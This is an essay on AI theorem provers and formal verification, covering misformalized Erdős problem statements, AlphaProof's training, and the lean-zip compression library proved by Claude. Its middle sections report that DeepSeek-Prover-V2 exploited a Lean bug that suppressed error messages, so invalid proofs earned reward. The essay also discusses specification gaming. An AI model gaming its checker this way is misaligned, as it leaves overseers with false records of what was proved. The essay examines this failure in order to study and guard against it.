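The share of wrong answers among the prover's results depends on the ratio of bad statements to faithful ones and on how often the prover settles each kind. In the first scenario, the prover is 45 times more likely to settle a bad statement than a faithful one, which turns odds of 1 to 19 into odds of 45 to 19. In the second, the stronger prover is only 1.8 times more likely to settle a bad statement than a faithful one. It still gets 45 wrong answers, and their share falls only because it settles more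 faithful statements.

The share was even higher than 70 per cent in a study of informal proofs, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). In December 2025 the team ran an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems then listed as open on Bloom's website. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, and an AI verifier selected the promising ones for mathematicians to grade. Of the 200 answers the mathematicians could definitely mark right or wrong, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the intended problem, and the other 50 (79 per cent) answered a different one. A perfect proof checker would have rejected the 137 flawed answers but accepted those 50.

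The figure would probably be lower for Lean proofs. Most of the mismatches arose because the team hadn't given Aletheia the website's conventions, and it used a different but legitimate meaning of a technical term. A prover working from a Lean statement can't do this, because the statement already fixes what each term means. Whoever wrote the statement can also choose the wrong meaning, but a reviewer can check the choice before anyone runs the prover.

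AlphaProof Nexus, a system from Google DeepMind, settled nine of the 353 formal statements of Erdős problems it attempted, or about 2.5 per cent. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously resolved. Two others remain open because the system settled only some of the parts, or a variant.

The seventh, problem 741, depends on the meaning of "density", the proportion of the whole numbers that a set contains. The proportion among the first *N* numbers may keep fluctuating as *N* grows, so mathematicians also define upper and lower density. The system disproved one part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density is still open. A report that an AI system had "solved problem 741" could have meant any of these versions, and a proof checker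 would have accepted a correct proof or disproof of any of them.

The evidence from simpler problems is more encouraging. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which a Gemini-based agent had translated into Lean. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them with a budget of $50 per conjecture. Adamczewski did not check the statements himself, and he thinks some are probably misformalized and that those are likely to be easier. But a human reviewer found no misformalization in the 44 of these conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus had settled earlier.

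This sample is useful because it contains only successes, where bad statements should be most concentrated. If the reviewer missed nothing and the 44 are typical, the share of successes whose formal statement doesn't match the intended problem is unlikely to exceed about 7 per cent. Conjectures about integer sequences mostly use elementary operations, so the result may not apply to other fields, especially to theorems that need thousands of lines of definitions.

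### Catching bad statements

People with expertise in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution to Formal Conjectures, but errors still get through. The maintainers later audited 100 of the repository's statements and found at least 14 that were unfaithful to their sources. Seven differed slightly but were no easier, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. A prover could therefore have succeeded on at least 3 per cent of the sample without proving the intended result. The sample contained no open problems, and half of it consisted of simple tests and background facts. Open problems could well have a higher error rate, because nobody has a proof to compare them with.

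The repository also has 2,144 tests, most of them simple facts that contributors have proved from its definitions. An attempt to prove that *x* + 1 meets the odd-coefficient definition would have failed and exposed the mistake. These tests work best on definitions, so they would not have helped with problem 124, whose definitions were fine.

Another method is to have a prover try to prove the negation of each statement. This finds errors like the one in Green's problem 58, where the case *N* = 1 refutes the formal statement. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, tries this on new submissions before the maintainers accept them, and periodically across the repository. A quick disproof of something experts believe is a strong hint that the formal statement is wrong. In *OEIS Open* and *FrontierMath Erdős*, a disproof also counts as a success, so an accidentally false statement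 can raise a model's score unless someone reads it.

Statements that are true but too easy have to be caught after a prover proves them. In the first invented scenario, that means reading 64 statements rather than 1,000. According to *Formal Conjectures*, when the maintainers inspect the proofs and disproofs that provers find, they mainly discover misformalizations, as the calculation predicts for a collection of hard problems. This is why they inspect every claimed solution to an open problem by hand.

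After someone finds a flaw in a problem's statement, they still have to decide what it should have said. For problem 728, Erdős asked for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that *a*!*b*! divides *n*!(*a* + *b* − *n*)!. He also required *a* and *b* to be greater than ε*n*, for a given constant ε, and *a* + *b* to exceed *n* by more than a given multiple of log *n*. If ε is less than 1, setting *b* equal to *n* gives an easy solution, because both products are then *a*!*n*! and *a* can be as large as one likes. Users of the Erdős Problems website concluded that Erdős must have wanted *a* + *b* to stay close to *n*. The repaired statement adds an upper limit on *a* + *b* − *n*, also a multiple of log *n*, and requires ε to be small.

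GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, operated by Kevin Barreto, produced a Lean proof of the repaired version. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, translated it into ordinary mathematics and described 728 as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. The mathematician Terence Tao more cautiously called 728 solved "in the spirit of the problem", as the website's community had reconstructed it. Barreto has stressed that the argument closely follows earlier human work. The repair made the problem harder and the result more interesting, but the proof doesn't establish whether the community guessed Erdős's intention correctly.

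Watching for easy proofs also misses some errors in the source. Feng and colleagues report that Aletheia's solution to problem 75 was correct and far from trivial. They learned that Bloom's website had the wrong problem only after they consulted outside experts. The site had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős himself had misstated it.

Writing and publishing the formal statement before anyone claims a proof helps. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI used the repository's existing statement for the Navier–Stokes theorem and changed only technical details such as imports and notation. OpenAI's model therefore could not have chosen a convenient version, and others had a chance to find mistakes in the statement before there was a proof. This doesn't prove that the statement matches the Clay Institute's wording.

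Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* contains 68 formal conjectures. Bloom chose the problems, picked the version that best represented each one, and personally reviewed the 18 statements that an AI system had newly formalized. Where a problem was ambiguous, he chose the reading closest to its spirit, which was usually the hardest, so a mistaken choice is more likely to understate a prover's success than to inflate it. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra settled 3 per cent and the other four models settled none. At rates that low, even a few unintentionally easy statements would have accounted for most of the successes.

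## Provers trained on a checker's verdict

Many AI provers learn from a proof checker through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many proofs, the checker scores each one, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A checker suits this work because it can score millions of attempts and its scores don't depend on how confident the writing sounds.

A wrong verdict does more damage in training than when a checker only filters finished proofs. A filter's mistake lets through one bad result, but a mistaken reward also teaches the model to repeat whatever earned it. The model also gets many chances to find such a mistake. Suppose that one in every thousand attempts (an invented figure) uses a trick that makes the checker accept an invalid proof. The Chinese company DeepSeek allowed its prover 1,024 attempts per problem in one test. At that rate, the trick would turn up at least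 once on about 64 per cent of the problems, including ones the model couldn't solve with a valid proof.

### AlphaProof's training loop

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A companion system for geometry solved a fourth, and their combined score would have earned a human contestant a silver medal. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature in November 2025, describes AlphaProof's method.

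Training AlphaProof required far more formal problems than people had written, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated problems written in ordinary language into Lean. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper, the model turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements.

AlphaProof then tries to prove or disprove each statement, rather like playing a board game. The position is the list of goals still to prove, and a move is a tactic. A neural network suggests moves and estimates how much work remains, while a search program explores the most promising sequences of moves. Lean carries out each tactic and returns either the new goals or an error. When no goals are left, the system has a proof of the statement or of its negation, and the network trains on the moves that led there. AlphaProof then uses the improved network to try statements that were too hard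 before.

Many of the translations are wrong. DAIR.AI gives the translator's success rate as 60 per cent on the first attempt. For training this matters less than one might expect, because a wrong translation is usually still a mathematical question with an answer. Suppose the original problem says that subtracting *b* from *a* and then adding *b* gives back *a*, and the translator writes it for natural numbers:

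```
theorem sub_then_add (a b : ℕ) : (a - b) + b = a
```

The identity (a − b) + b = a is true for integers but false when formalized with Lean's natural numbers, where subtraction stops at zero. There, 2 − 3 is 0, and adding 3 gives 3 instead of 2. AlphaProof can earn its reward by disproving the formal statement, and because the disproof is correct mathematics, the network learns something about natural numbers in Lean. If AlphaProof could only prove statements, it would have spent its whole search on this one and learned nothing.

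A prover could learn bad habits from a few kinds of mistranslation. For example, if a statement's hypotheses contradict each other, the quickest way to prove it is to derive the contradiction. A prover trained on many such statements may learn to look for contradictions first, which wastes effort on a well-posed problem.

AlphaProof also trained on statements that were not meant to match the problems it had to solve. According to Google DeepMind (2024), it kept training during the olympiad on variations of the contest problems it had generated, until it found full solutions. An easier variation is useful practice even if its answer differs from that of the real problem.

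People translated the olympiad problems by hand because the final score would be meaningful only if the translations were accurate. The millions of training statements did not have to meet that standard. An automatic translator that fails four times in ten would probably have got at least one of the six problems wrong. If a mistake made a problem easier, the prover would have been more likely to "solve" it, as with the Erdős problems.

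### The smaller DeepSeek model

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on 30 April 2025 in versions with 7 billion and 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. DeepSeek trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding proofs that its checking program accepted. The larger model solved 49 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems written in Lean, far more than any earlier system had solved.

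DeepSeek also reported that the smaller model had unexpectedly solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the larger one hadn't, raising the combined total to 62. DeepSeek credited a technique for handling the sizes of finite sets, which it presented as a skill discovered through reinforcement learning. It printed two of the proofs.

An oddity in the scores might have prompted a closer look. When the models answered without first writing out their reasoning, the smaller one solved 23 PutnamBench problems and the larger one only 16. In the same mode, the larger model did better on the other four benchmarks DeepSeek used.

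Wang Jingting was the first to question the two proofs, just from reading them in print. On 1 May, Wang wrote in *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat server, that neither seemed to prove anything non-trivial. Within hours, other users had run the proofs and confirmed that both were incomplete.

Both proofs used a Lean command that searches the library for a useful lemma. If the search fails, the command leaves a placeholder, much like `sorry`, and Lean should warn that the proof is unfinished. The technique DeepSeek had praised caused a second, unrelated error. In Lean 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, the combination made Lean suppress both the warning and the error message and abandon the theorem without adding it to its list of proved results. Huajian Xin, who had worked on DeepSeek's provers, said that the previous prover relied on Lean's warning messages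 to judge a proof and that the new one should use the same mechanism. A proof that produced no warning or error therefore earned the reward, although the kernel had never checked it.

Thomas Zhu, who traced the fault in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors* (2025), at first thought the model had hit it by coincidence. He changed his mind because the smaller model used the set-size technique "completely out of the blue", in problems where the technique's only apparent use was to trigger the fault.

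Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, classified the fault as a user-interface bug because nobody could use the supposed theorem to prove anything else. Lean 4.13.0 had fixed it months before DeepSeek published its results. Zhu found a variant that still affected the current version, and Morrison announced a fix two days later.

### What happened to the scores

The table separates DeepSeek's reported successes that depended on the Lean fault from those that depended on bad formal statements. MiniF2F is a benchmark of mostly school-level competition problems, and CombiBench is a benchmark of combinatorics problems.

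| Reported success | What was wrong | Correction | Would a kernel check have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model's two printed PutnamBench proofs | Lean never added the theorems | The combined total of 62 no longer stands | Yes |
| One proof from miniF2F's validation set | The same fault | 222 of 244 became 221 | Yes |
| Two of the larger model's 49 PutnamBench proofs | Formal statements much too easy | 49 became 47 | No |
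| One CombiBench proof | The problem's hypotheses contradicted each other | DeepSeek described the case in its revised paper | No |

The drop from 49 to 47 came from mistakes in two of the formal problem statements, not from the Lean fault. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, ran all 49 proofs through SafeVerify, a separate checking tool, and every one passed. He then found the mistakes by comparing the formal statements with the original problems. After he sent DeepSeek the corrected statements, the score was 47.

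The revised paper, published that summer, acknowledges that the smaller model used the fault to pass several PutnamBench problems. The two printed examples are proofs of problems A4 from 2005 and B4 from 2007. Outsiders reran the first proof, and the checker wrongly accepted it again. The second had formatting errors as printed, but it appeared to exploit the same fault. Zhu strongly suspected that all the smaller model's proofs using the set-size technique were also invalid.

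A smaller prover probably wrote the bad miniF2F proof too, though this is less clear. In DeepSeek's original breakdown, only two validation successes came from the larger model's final run, both in a different category of problem from this one. The other 220 came from an earlier stage in which a general-purpose model split problems into parts and a 7-billion-parameter prover worked on the parts. GasStationManager, the pseudonymous developer of SafeVerify, attributed this one to the larger model because the proof disappeared from the published files and the larger model's validation score fell by one.

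Users of the chat server checked all 439 published miniF2F solutions and found only one false proof, the one from the validation set. The main result, a score of 88.9 per cent on the separate test set, did not change.

### A reward needs a stricter check than a warning message

Several standard checks would have missed the fault. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) reviews them for DeepSeek. Compiling the files would have revealed no error. The tool lean4checker, which rechecks theorems with the kernel, would also have found no error, because Lean had never exported the false theorem. The axiom report would have helped only indirectly, by showing that no such theorem existed.

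An autograder that Rob Lewis had written to mark students' homework did catch it. The autograder looks in the submission for the theorem the teacher set, so it reported the theorem as missing. Comparator also works from a separate statement of the theorem. A training program that checks only whether Lean reported an error lacks this protection.

Better checks take longer, which matters when a developer scores thousands of attempts at each problem. One valid miniF2F proof took minutes to check and needed almost 18 gigabytes of memory. In a reply to Rute, GasStationManager nevertheless advised laboratories to build the safest possible checking into training, because correcting the reward afterwards wastes the computing power already used. This advice seems right, at least for proofs that the model will learn from. A developer can run a quick check on every attempt and a strict one on the small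 fraction that pass.

### Proofs, programs and easy rewards

Rewarding a model for passing a formal check is safer for proofs than for programs. Once a theorem is stated correctly, it hardly matters which valid proof training favours, because they all establish the same fact, even if some are much uglier. But programs that meet the same specification can differ enormously in how useful they are to the user.

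When a sorting specification requires only ordered output, a program that always returns the empty list earns the same reward as a real sorting program and is far easier to verify. Suppose a model makes 200 attempts. In 190 it tries to write a real sorting program, and a tenth of these pass. The other 10 return the empty list, and all of them pass. Of the 29 accepted programs, 10 are therefore useless. If the model learns to produce each kind of program in the same proportion as in the accepted set, the share that return the empty list rises from 5 per cent to 34 per cent. Two more rounds raise it to 84 and then 98 per cent.

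These numbers are invented, and the honest attempts would also improve with training, which would slow the takeover. But the useless program can still take over if it is rewarded more often than the real one, even if each reward is no larger.

DeepSeek's CombiBench proof has a close equivalent in software. A program's specification usually lists conditions the caller must guarantee before the program runs. If those conditions contradict each other, no input satisfies them, so every program meets the specification. DeepSeek's cases all involve theorems, but extending them to code is a fairly safe inference, because a verifier can prove anything from contradictory conditions, just as Lean can from contradictory hypotheses.

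### The alignment argument

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, call this behaviour specification gaming. They treat a specification as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal. The proxy and the goal agree in most of the cases the specification's author thought about, but a model under strong pressure to satisfy the proxy tries many others and keeps whatever satisfies it.

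A perfect checker would have rejected the proofs that never reached the kernel, but it would still have accepted the proofs of the two easy PutnamBench statements and the contradictory CombiBench problem. Better checking might even make such cases more common, because once broken proofs are no longer rewarded, training would push the model more toward finding weak statements.

DeepSeek's provers offer some support for the claim that stronger optimisation finds more of these gaps. Only the new version seems to have used the loophole. The previous version, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, trained in the same testing environment and could have used it too, but Xin had not seen the search command in any of its proofs. The new prover also apparently exploited a faulty statement in miniF2F's test set that Kimina-Prover, an earlier system, had failed to solve.

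The two sizes of the new prover complicate this. The larger model was much better at mathematics, yet all 49 of its PutnamBench proofs were genuine, and DeepSeek reported no sign of the set-size technique in its output. Tricks offer less benefit when a model can solve a problem without them. The danger may be greatest when a developer trains a model hard on tasks beyond its ability, because then only tricks earn a reward.

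Rute was surprised that the model hadn't used the trick more, since in principle the trick could "solve" any problem. Another user suggested that training had stopped before the model settled on using it. DeepSeek has not released training code that would let outsiders test this explanation.

### Can people repair a formal reward?

The best reply to the alignment argument is that people can read a specification. Developers often train language models against a learned reward model rather than a specification. This is a second neural network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and its standard of quality is spread over billions of numbers. When someone finds a bad answer that it rates highly, they can add the example to its training data and retrain it, but they can't look up which rule was wrong or be sure that retraining hasn't introduced a different fault.

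The DeepSeek episode shows how much easier errors can be to find and correct when the reward is formal. One reader recognised the empty proofs without special tools. Zhu identified the part of Lean responsible within two days and soon found the change that had repaired it. Tsoukalas corrected two statements without casting doubt on the other 47 results. People could also run the old proofs through a better checker and get a definite answer for each, which is hard to imagine with a reward model's ratings.

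Someone has to read the statements and proofs carefully to find their faults. DeepSeek looked at the two empty proofs and still printed them as examples of a new skill. The two faulty PutnamBench statements were public, but Tsoukalas found the mistakes only when he checked the larger model's successes. People also have to agree on the repairs. Rute complained that miniF2F existed in far too many versions, each with different corrections. The version DeepSeek used still had many false or trivially true problems, but the record scores were set on it. The company Harmonic had a much cleaner version that nobody else used.

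*ProofGate*, an audit of published proofs by DeepSeek's and Kimina's provers, argues that a single benchmark score mixes up three questions: whether the proof is genuine, whether the formal statement matches the problem, and whether the problem is vacuous. The right software can largely settle the first, but reading the statement is the most reliable way to answer the other two.

Reviewing statements and specifications by hand is practical for a benchmark, where a maintainer can read a few dozen solved problems, or for an important program with one specification. It isn't practical for AlphaProof's training set, whose 80 million statements would take a person more than 650 years of full-time work at one minute each. Leaving them unreviewed does little harm when the statements only provide practice in proving theorems. It would be more serious with machine-written program specifications, because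 the model would learn to write whatever programs the weak specifications let through.

Software can screen the statements, and *ProofGate* includes two such checks. One looks for a counterexample, so it misses statements that are true but too easy. The other scores how well the formal statement matches the informal one. If a neural network produces that score, a prover trained on the statements it approves will again depend on a learned judge, whose mistakes are just as hard to find.

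## A compression library written and proved by AI agents

In early 2026 the Lean developer Kim Morrison had Claude rewrite zlib in Lean and prove theorems about the new code. Zlib is a C library that compresses data without losing any of it, and many programs include a copy. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (CC, 2026) reports that the Lean version, lean-zip, took about 660 sessions with Claude Code between 19 February and 22 April.

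In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura describes how Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format and ran zlib's existing tests on it. Claude then proved theorems about that version and began a faster one, which it would have to prove equivalent to the first. It had little human guidance and no special training in proving theorems. De Moura notes that zlib was a fairly easy target because it does one thing at a time and has a clear written standard.

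### The main theorem in plain words

With shorter names, the main theorem in de Moura's account reads:

```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (h : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

The theorem means that if you compress any data of fewer than 1,073,741,824 bytes (one gibibyte) at any level and then decompress the result, the decompressor will finish without an error and return exactly the original data. The level is a setting that lets users trade speed for smaller files. Tests could never establish this guarantee, because nobody can run every possible input.

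The size limit comes from how Claude ensured that the code would finish, not from compression itself. A Lean function must be shown to finish before people can reason about it freely, and a common way to guarantee this is to give the function a counter, called fuel, that goes down at every step. If the fuel runs out, the function stops without completing its work. Claude chose an amount of fuel and then had to limit the data to a size that could be processed before the fuel ran out. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit.

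By June the theorem had changed. The version in Lean's slides (2026) of 4 June lets the caller choose the limit:

```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (limit : Nat) (h : data.size ≤ limit) :
    decompress (compress data level) limit = .ok data
```

This is more general because the caller can pick a large enough limit for data of any size. CC's slides of 20 May show a similar three-line theorem with the same kind of limit, but the text beneath it still incorrectly describes it as covering every input under 1 GiB.

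Programs that decompress files from strangers need protection against zip bombs, which are small files that expand until they fill the computer's memory. The usual defence is to limit the output, but the theorem doesn't prove that the new limit is enforced. It only covers data that fits within the limit, so a decompressor that ignored `limit` altogether would satisfy it. Someone would have to prove separately that the decompressor never returns more than `limit` bytes, whatever file it receives.

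### A compressor that does nothing

Here is a much simpler library that satisfies the original theorem:

```
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data

def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data

theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data := rfl
```

Both functions return their input unchanged. The proof is a single word, and the theorem needs no size limit. A model rewarded only for proving a round trip could earn its reward with these functions, just as it could with the empty-list program under a weak sorting specification.

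A specification can't fix this by requiring every output to be smaller than its input, because no lossless compressor can achieve that. There are fewer short files than long ones, so two different files would end up with the same compressed version, and the decompressor couldn't tell which to return. Requiring only that no file grows is also too strong, because a similar counting argument shows that a lossless compressor that never makes a file longer can't make any file shorter either. Real compressors therefore let some files grow slightly. Zlib's level 0 is not very different from the do-nothing library, since it only copies the data into blocks with short headers.

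A specification could instead limit how much a file may grow, and developers could use benchmarks to measure how well the library compresses typical data. This seems reasonable, because people will notice if a compression library doesn't compress.

A more serious gap in the round-trip theorem is that it only covers files produced by lean-zip's own compressor. People mostly decompress files that other programs made, and some of those files are damaged or malicious. A library whose format no other program could read would still satisfy the theorem.

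### Which theorems mention DEFLATE?

The lean-zip library is supposed to use DEFLATE, the compression format inside zlib, gzip and ZIP files. *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification* (Deutsch, 1996) defines the format in English. DEFLATE replaces repeated data with references to earlier occurrences and uses Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes. Before anyone can prove that a program follows the format, someone has to turn the English into a formal specification.

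De Moura also mentions round-trip theorems for raw DEFLATE and gzip. Despite their names, they have the same gap as the zlib theorem, because the do-nothing library would satisfy them too.

The best evidence of a stronger connection is *Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, a set of instructions for AI agents writing proofs of this kind. It never mentions lean-zip, but it very probably describes the same code, because its main example, `inflate_deflateRaw`, has the same name and nearly the same wording as the lean-zip theorem on CC's slides. The proofs it outlines use a simple decoder that reads one bit at a time and follows the layout in Deutsch's document. For each compression method, one theorem describes the exact bits the compressor writes. Others show that the simple decoder recovers the data from those bits and leaves fewer than eight bits of padding.

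The do-nothing library would fail here. In DEFLATE, the first bit of a block shows whether it is the last one, and the next two bits give its type. Suppose the data is a single byte of eight 1s. The do-nothing compressor outputs that byte. The simple decoder reads the first 1 as marking the last block and the next two as type 11, which the standard reserves as an error. It rejects the file, so nobody could prove that the decoder recovers the data.

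These theorems therefore tie lean-zip's compressor to a formal description of DEFLATE, provided that the simple decoder implements the format correctly. If the decoder and the compressor shared a mistake, the proofs would still hold. For example, DEFLATE writes Huffman codes starting from the most significant bit and other numbers starting from the least significant. If Claude had reversed the Huffman codes in both the decoder and the compressor, every round trip would still have worked, but no other program could have read the files. Zlib's test suite helps catch such mistakes, because one that affects every ordinary file will show up in the first few tests.

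For files from other programs, lean-zip also needs a theorem that its real decompressor accepts everything the simple decoder accepts and produces the same output. The instructions mention a theorem, `inflate_complete`, that may do this, but they don't include its statement.

People faced the same problem when they verified DEFLATE by hand. Senjak (2018) wrote a formal specification in Rocq because the English standard was hard to read and confusing in places. He proved that his compressor and decompressor were inverses of each other, but acknowledged that nobody could prove the specification itself correct, so he tested the work on real files. Anyone who formalizes the standard has to make some choices because it is incomplete. Nayuki's *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* collects questions that came up while writing a decompressor from the standard alone.

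Stronger theorems are not necessarily expensive. In ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer describes writing a decompressor for Zstandard, a newer format, in Lean. Part of it builds a decoding table from a list of symbol probabilities. Language models took about 20 minutes to prove four properties of every table the function can produce:

- The table has the right size.
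- Each symbol has the right number of entries.
- Every entry leads to a valid next position.
- For each symbol that can occur and each possible next position, exactly one of the symbol's entries leads there.

A fast decoder relies on all four of these properties, but a round-trip theorem includes none of them. The four properties also don't fully determine the table. If two symbols are equally likely, swapping their entries throughout produces a table that still has all four properties but decodes each symbol as the other. The programmer used the three sample tables printed in the Zstandard standard as ordinary tests, which would detect a swap affecting one of those tables even though the proof would still hold.

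### 105 million attempts to break lean-zip

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who three months later found the kernel bug behind the Collatz disproof, had a Claude agent look for faults in lean-zip. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes the test. Gopinathan first deleted the theorems, specifications and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was supposed to be correct and give up early. Gopinathan also removed the optional links to the original C library, so that only Lean code remained.

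The agent mainly used fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of altered inputs to detect crashes. It ran 16 of them for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including the compressor, the decompressors and the code that unpacks ZIP and tar archives. It used other tools to detect illegal uses of memory, and wrote 48 test files based on old vulnerabilities in zlib. In 105,823,818 executions, it found four inputs that crashed the program and one memory vulnerability. None of the memory faults was in lean-zip's own code.

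This is a good result for a type of program with a long history of memory bugs, but the round-trip proof probably contributed little to it. The fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors, so a decompressor that returned the wrong bytes without crashing would have passed. Lean prevents most memory errors in ordinary code even without theorems about it, because reading from an array requires either a proof that the position is valid or a check while the program runs. The archive parser, which had no theorems, had no memory errors of its own. Claude, which assessed the code without knowing about the proofs, also credited Lean's type system.

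Gopinathan doesn't report running the same fuzzers on the C version of zlib, so the test can't show how many faults the move to Lean prevented.

### An overflow below the proofs and a crash beside them

The memory vulnerability was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses for basic jobs such as reserving memory. When a program requested an extremely large array, a calculation could overflow and produce a small number. The runtime then reserved too little memory, and the program could write past the end of it. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had the fault.

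The runtime is part of the trusted base. Lean-zip's theorems are about the logical definitions of its functions, in which an array always has room for its contents, so no proof about lean-zip could have exposed the overflow. Rechecking the proofs with an independent kernel wouldn't have exposed it either, because the proofs were valid. As with the string-slicing fault Trail of Bits found in September, the compiled program behaved differently from the logical definitions.

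The other fault was in lean-zip's archive parser, which reads the list of files inside a ZIP archive. The parser tried to reserve as much memory as the contents would need according to the size stated in the archive, without checking that figure against the archive's actual size. A malicious file could therefore crash the program, an attack known as a denial of service. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first.

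Nobody had written a specification for the parser, so this fault didn't contradict any theorem. A round-trip theorem for archives wouldn't have ruled it out, because such a theorem covers only archives that lean-zip creates, and those never contain false sizes. The parser needed a specification that covered every possible file, such as "never request more data than the archive contains". Proving that the parser met it would also have kept malicious archives from reaching the fault in the runtime, because the false sizes got there through the parser. So a theorem about code above the trusted base can sometimes protect users from a fault inside it.

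Whether lean-zip "had a bug" depends on whether you mean the functions with proofs or the program that people run. Lean was right to accept the proofs, although Gopinathan's title suggests otherwise. But anyone who installs a compression library also gets the parser and the runtime, and a crash in either matters to them whether or not the theorems covered that code.

When Gopinathan updated the post, a fix for the runtime was awaiting approval. In an essay published before the test, de Moura writes that people need to trust only a small kernel and that everything else is outside the trust boundary. This is roughly right about whether a theorem is true, but anyone who runs the program must also trust the compiler and the runtime. Lean's slides of 4 June show the restated theorem but still describe the AI as having "proved the code correct".

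Developers can reduce their reliance on some of these parts. The same slides describe SampCert, a Lean library that protects people's privacy by adding carefully measured random noise to data. Amazon uses it in production. SampCert's developers wrote their own tool to translate the verified code for that use, so they have to trust that tool instead of Lean's compiler.

### The same test on a compiler verified by people

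Gopinathan compares the result to an earlier study of CompCert, a C compiler. The computer scientist Xavier Leroy and his colleagues had used Rocq to prove that the machine code CompCert produces behaves as the C program requires. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and ordinary compilers with a tool called Csmith. Csmith generates random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers, and runs the compiled programs to compare their outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler has made a mistake.

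Over three years, Csmith found more than 325 unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers. In CompCert, the team found six bugs that produced wrong code. All six were in the unverified front end, which translates C into the form that the verified part works on. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so the compiler could produce an invalid instruction, which the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected. The team also found a few crashes.

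By early 2011, Csmith could no longer find any wrong-code errors in the development version of CompCert, despite about six years of processor time. It had found errors in the optimisation stages of every other compiler it tested. Leroy had also responded to the error reports by extending the proofs to some of the conversions the front end had got wrong.

This is much stronger evidence for verification than the lean-zip test, because Csmith checked the same property that was proved for CompCert and easily found violations of it in compilers without proofs. A comparable test of lean-zip would decompress many files with both lean-zip and the original zlib and compare the results.

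### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems that keep data consistent across several computers: IronFleet, which uses Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, which use Rocq. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Some could crash a server or give clients wrong answers.

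Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the team's name for the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. In Chapar, for instance, the proofs assumed that the network would deliver each message once, but the program used a protocol that can lose or duplicate them. Two bugs were in the verification tools.

The other three were in the specifications. IronFleet was meant to make each client request take effect exactly once, but its specification didn't fully require this, so a version of the server that carried out some requests twice could have passed verification. Nobody had set out to weaken the specification, and the developers were experts working on a system they had designed themselves.

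The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, which are the most intricate part of such systems, but they did find protocol bugs among the faults that developers had reported in similar unverified systems. Verification had a real benefit, but the three research systems still had 16 bugs, so users can infer very little about the reliability of a whole program from the word "verified" alone.

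### What seL4's developers assume

The seL4 developers, who verified an operating-system kernel in Isabelle, publish a list of the assumptions their proofs rely on. (Unlike Lean's kernel, an operating-system kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs apart.) The table compares several of these assumptions with their nearest equivalents for lean-zip. The lean-zip equivalents were chosen for this comparison and don't come from an official list.

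| What seL4's proofs assume | Nearest equivalent for lean-zip |
|---|---|
| The assembly code, about 340 lines in the ARM version, is correct | Lean's C++ runtime is correct |
| The startup code, about 1,200 lines, is correct | The archive parser is correct |
| The processor works as specified, and the kernel manages its caches correctly | The processor and the operating system work as specified |
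| No other device writes to memory without permission | No other program changes lean-zip's memory |
| For the proof of confidentiality, the model includes every way that information can leak | None, because the round-trip theorem isn't about secrecy |

The two faults Gopinathan found violated the first two assumptions in the right-hand column. The seL4 team has also proved that the compiled program matches the C code for some processors, so users of those processors don't have to trust the compiler. Lean-zip's users have to trust both Lean's compiler and the C compiler that processes its output.

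The last row concerns leaks that a formal model can miss. The seL4 developers say their model doesn't include every channel. For example, a program can learn secrets from how long an operation takes. The CRIME attack of 2012 exploited a leak through compression, recovering login cookies from encrypted web traffic by observing how well the data compressed. Even a perfect implementation of DEFLATE would have leaked the cookies, and no round-trip theorem would have revealed the leak.

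### Where the bugs were, and what the proofs prevented

The faults in lean-zip were in much the same places as in the systems that people had verified. Nobody found that code covered by the proofs violated a proved property. The faults were in neighbouring code without proofs, in the underlying software, or, for CompCert and the distributed systems, in the specifications.

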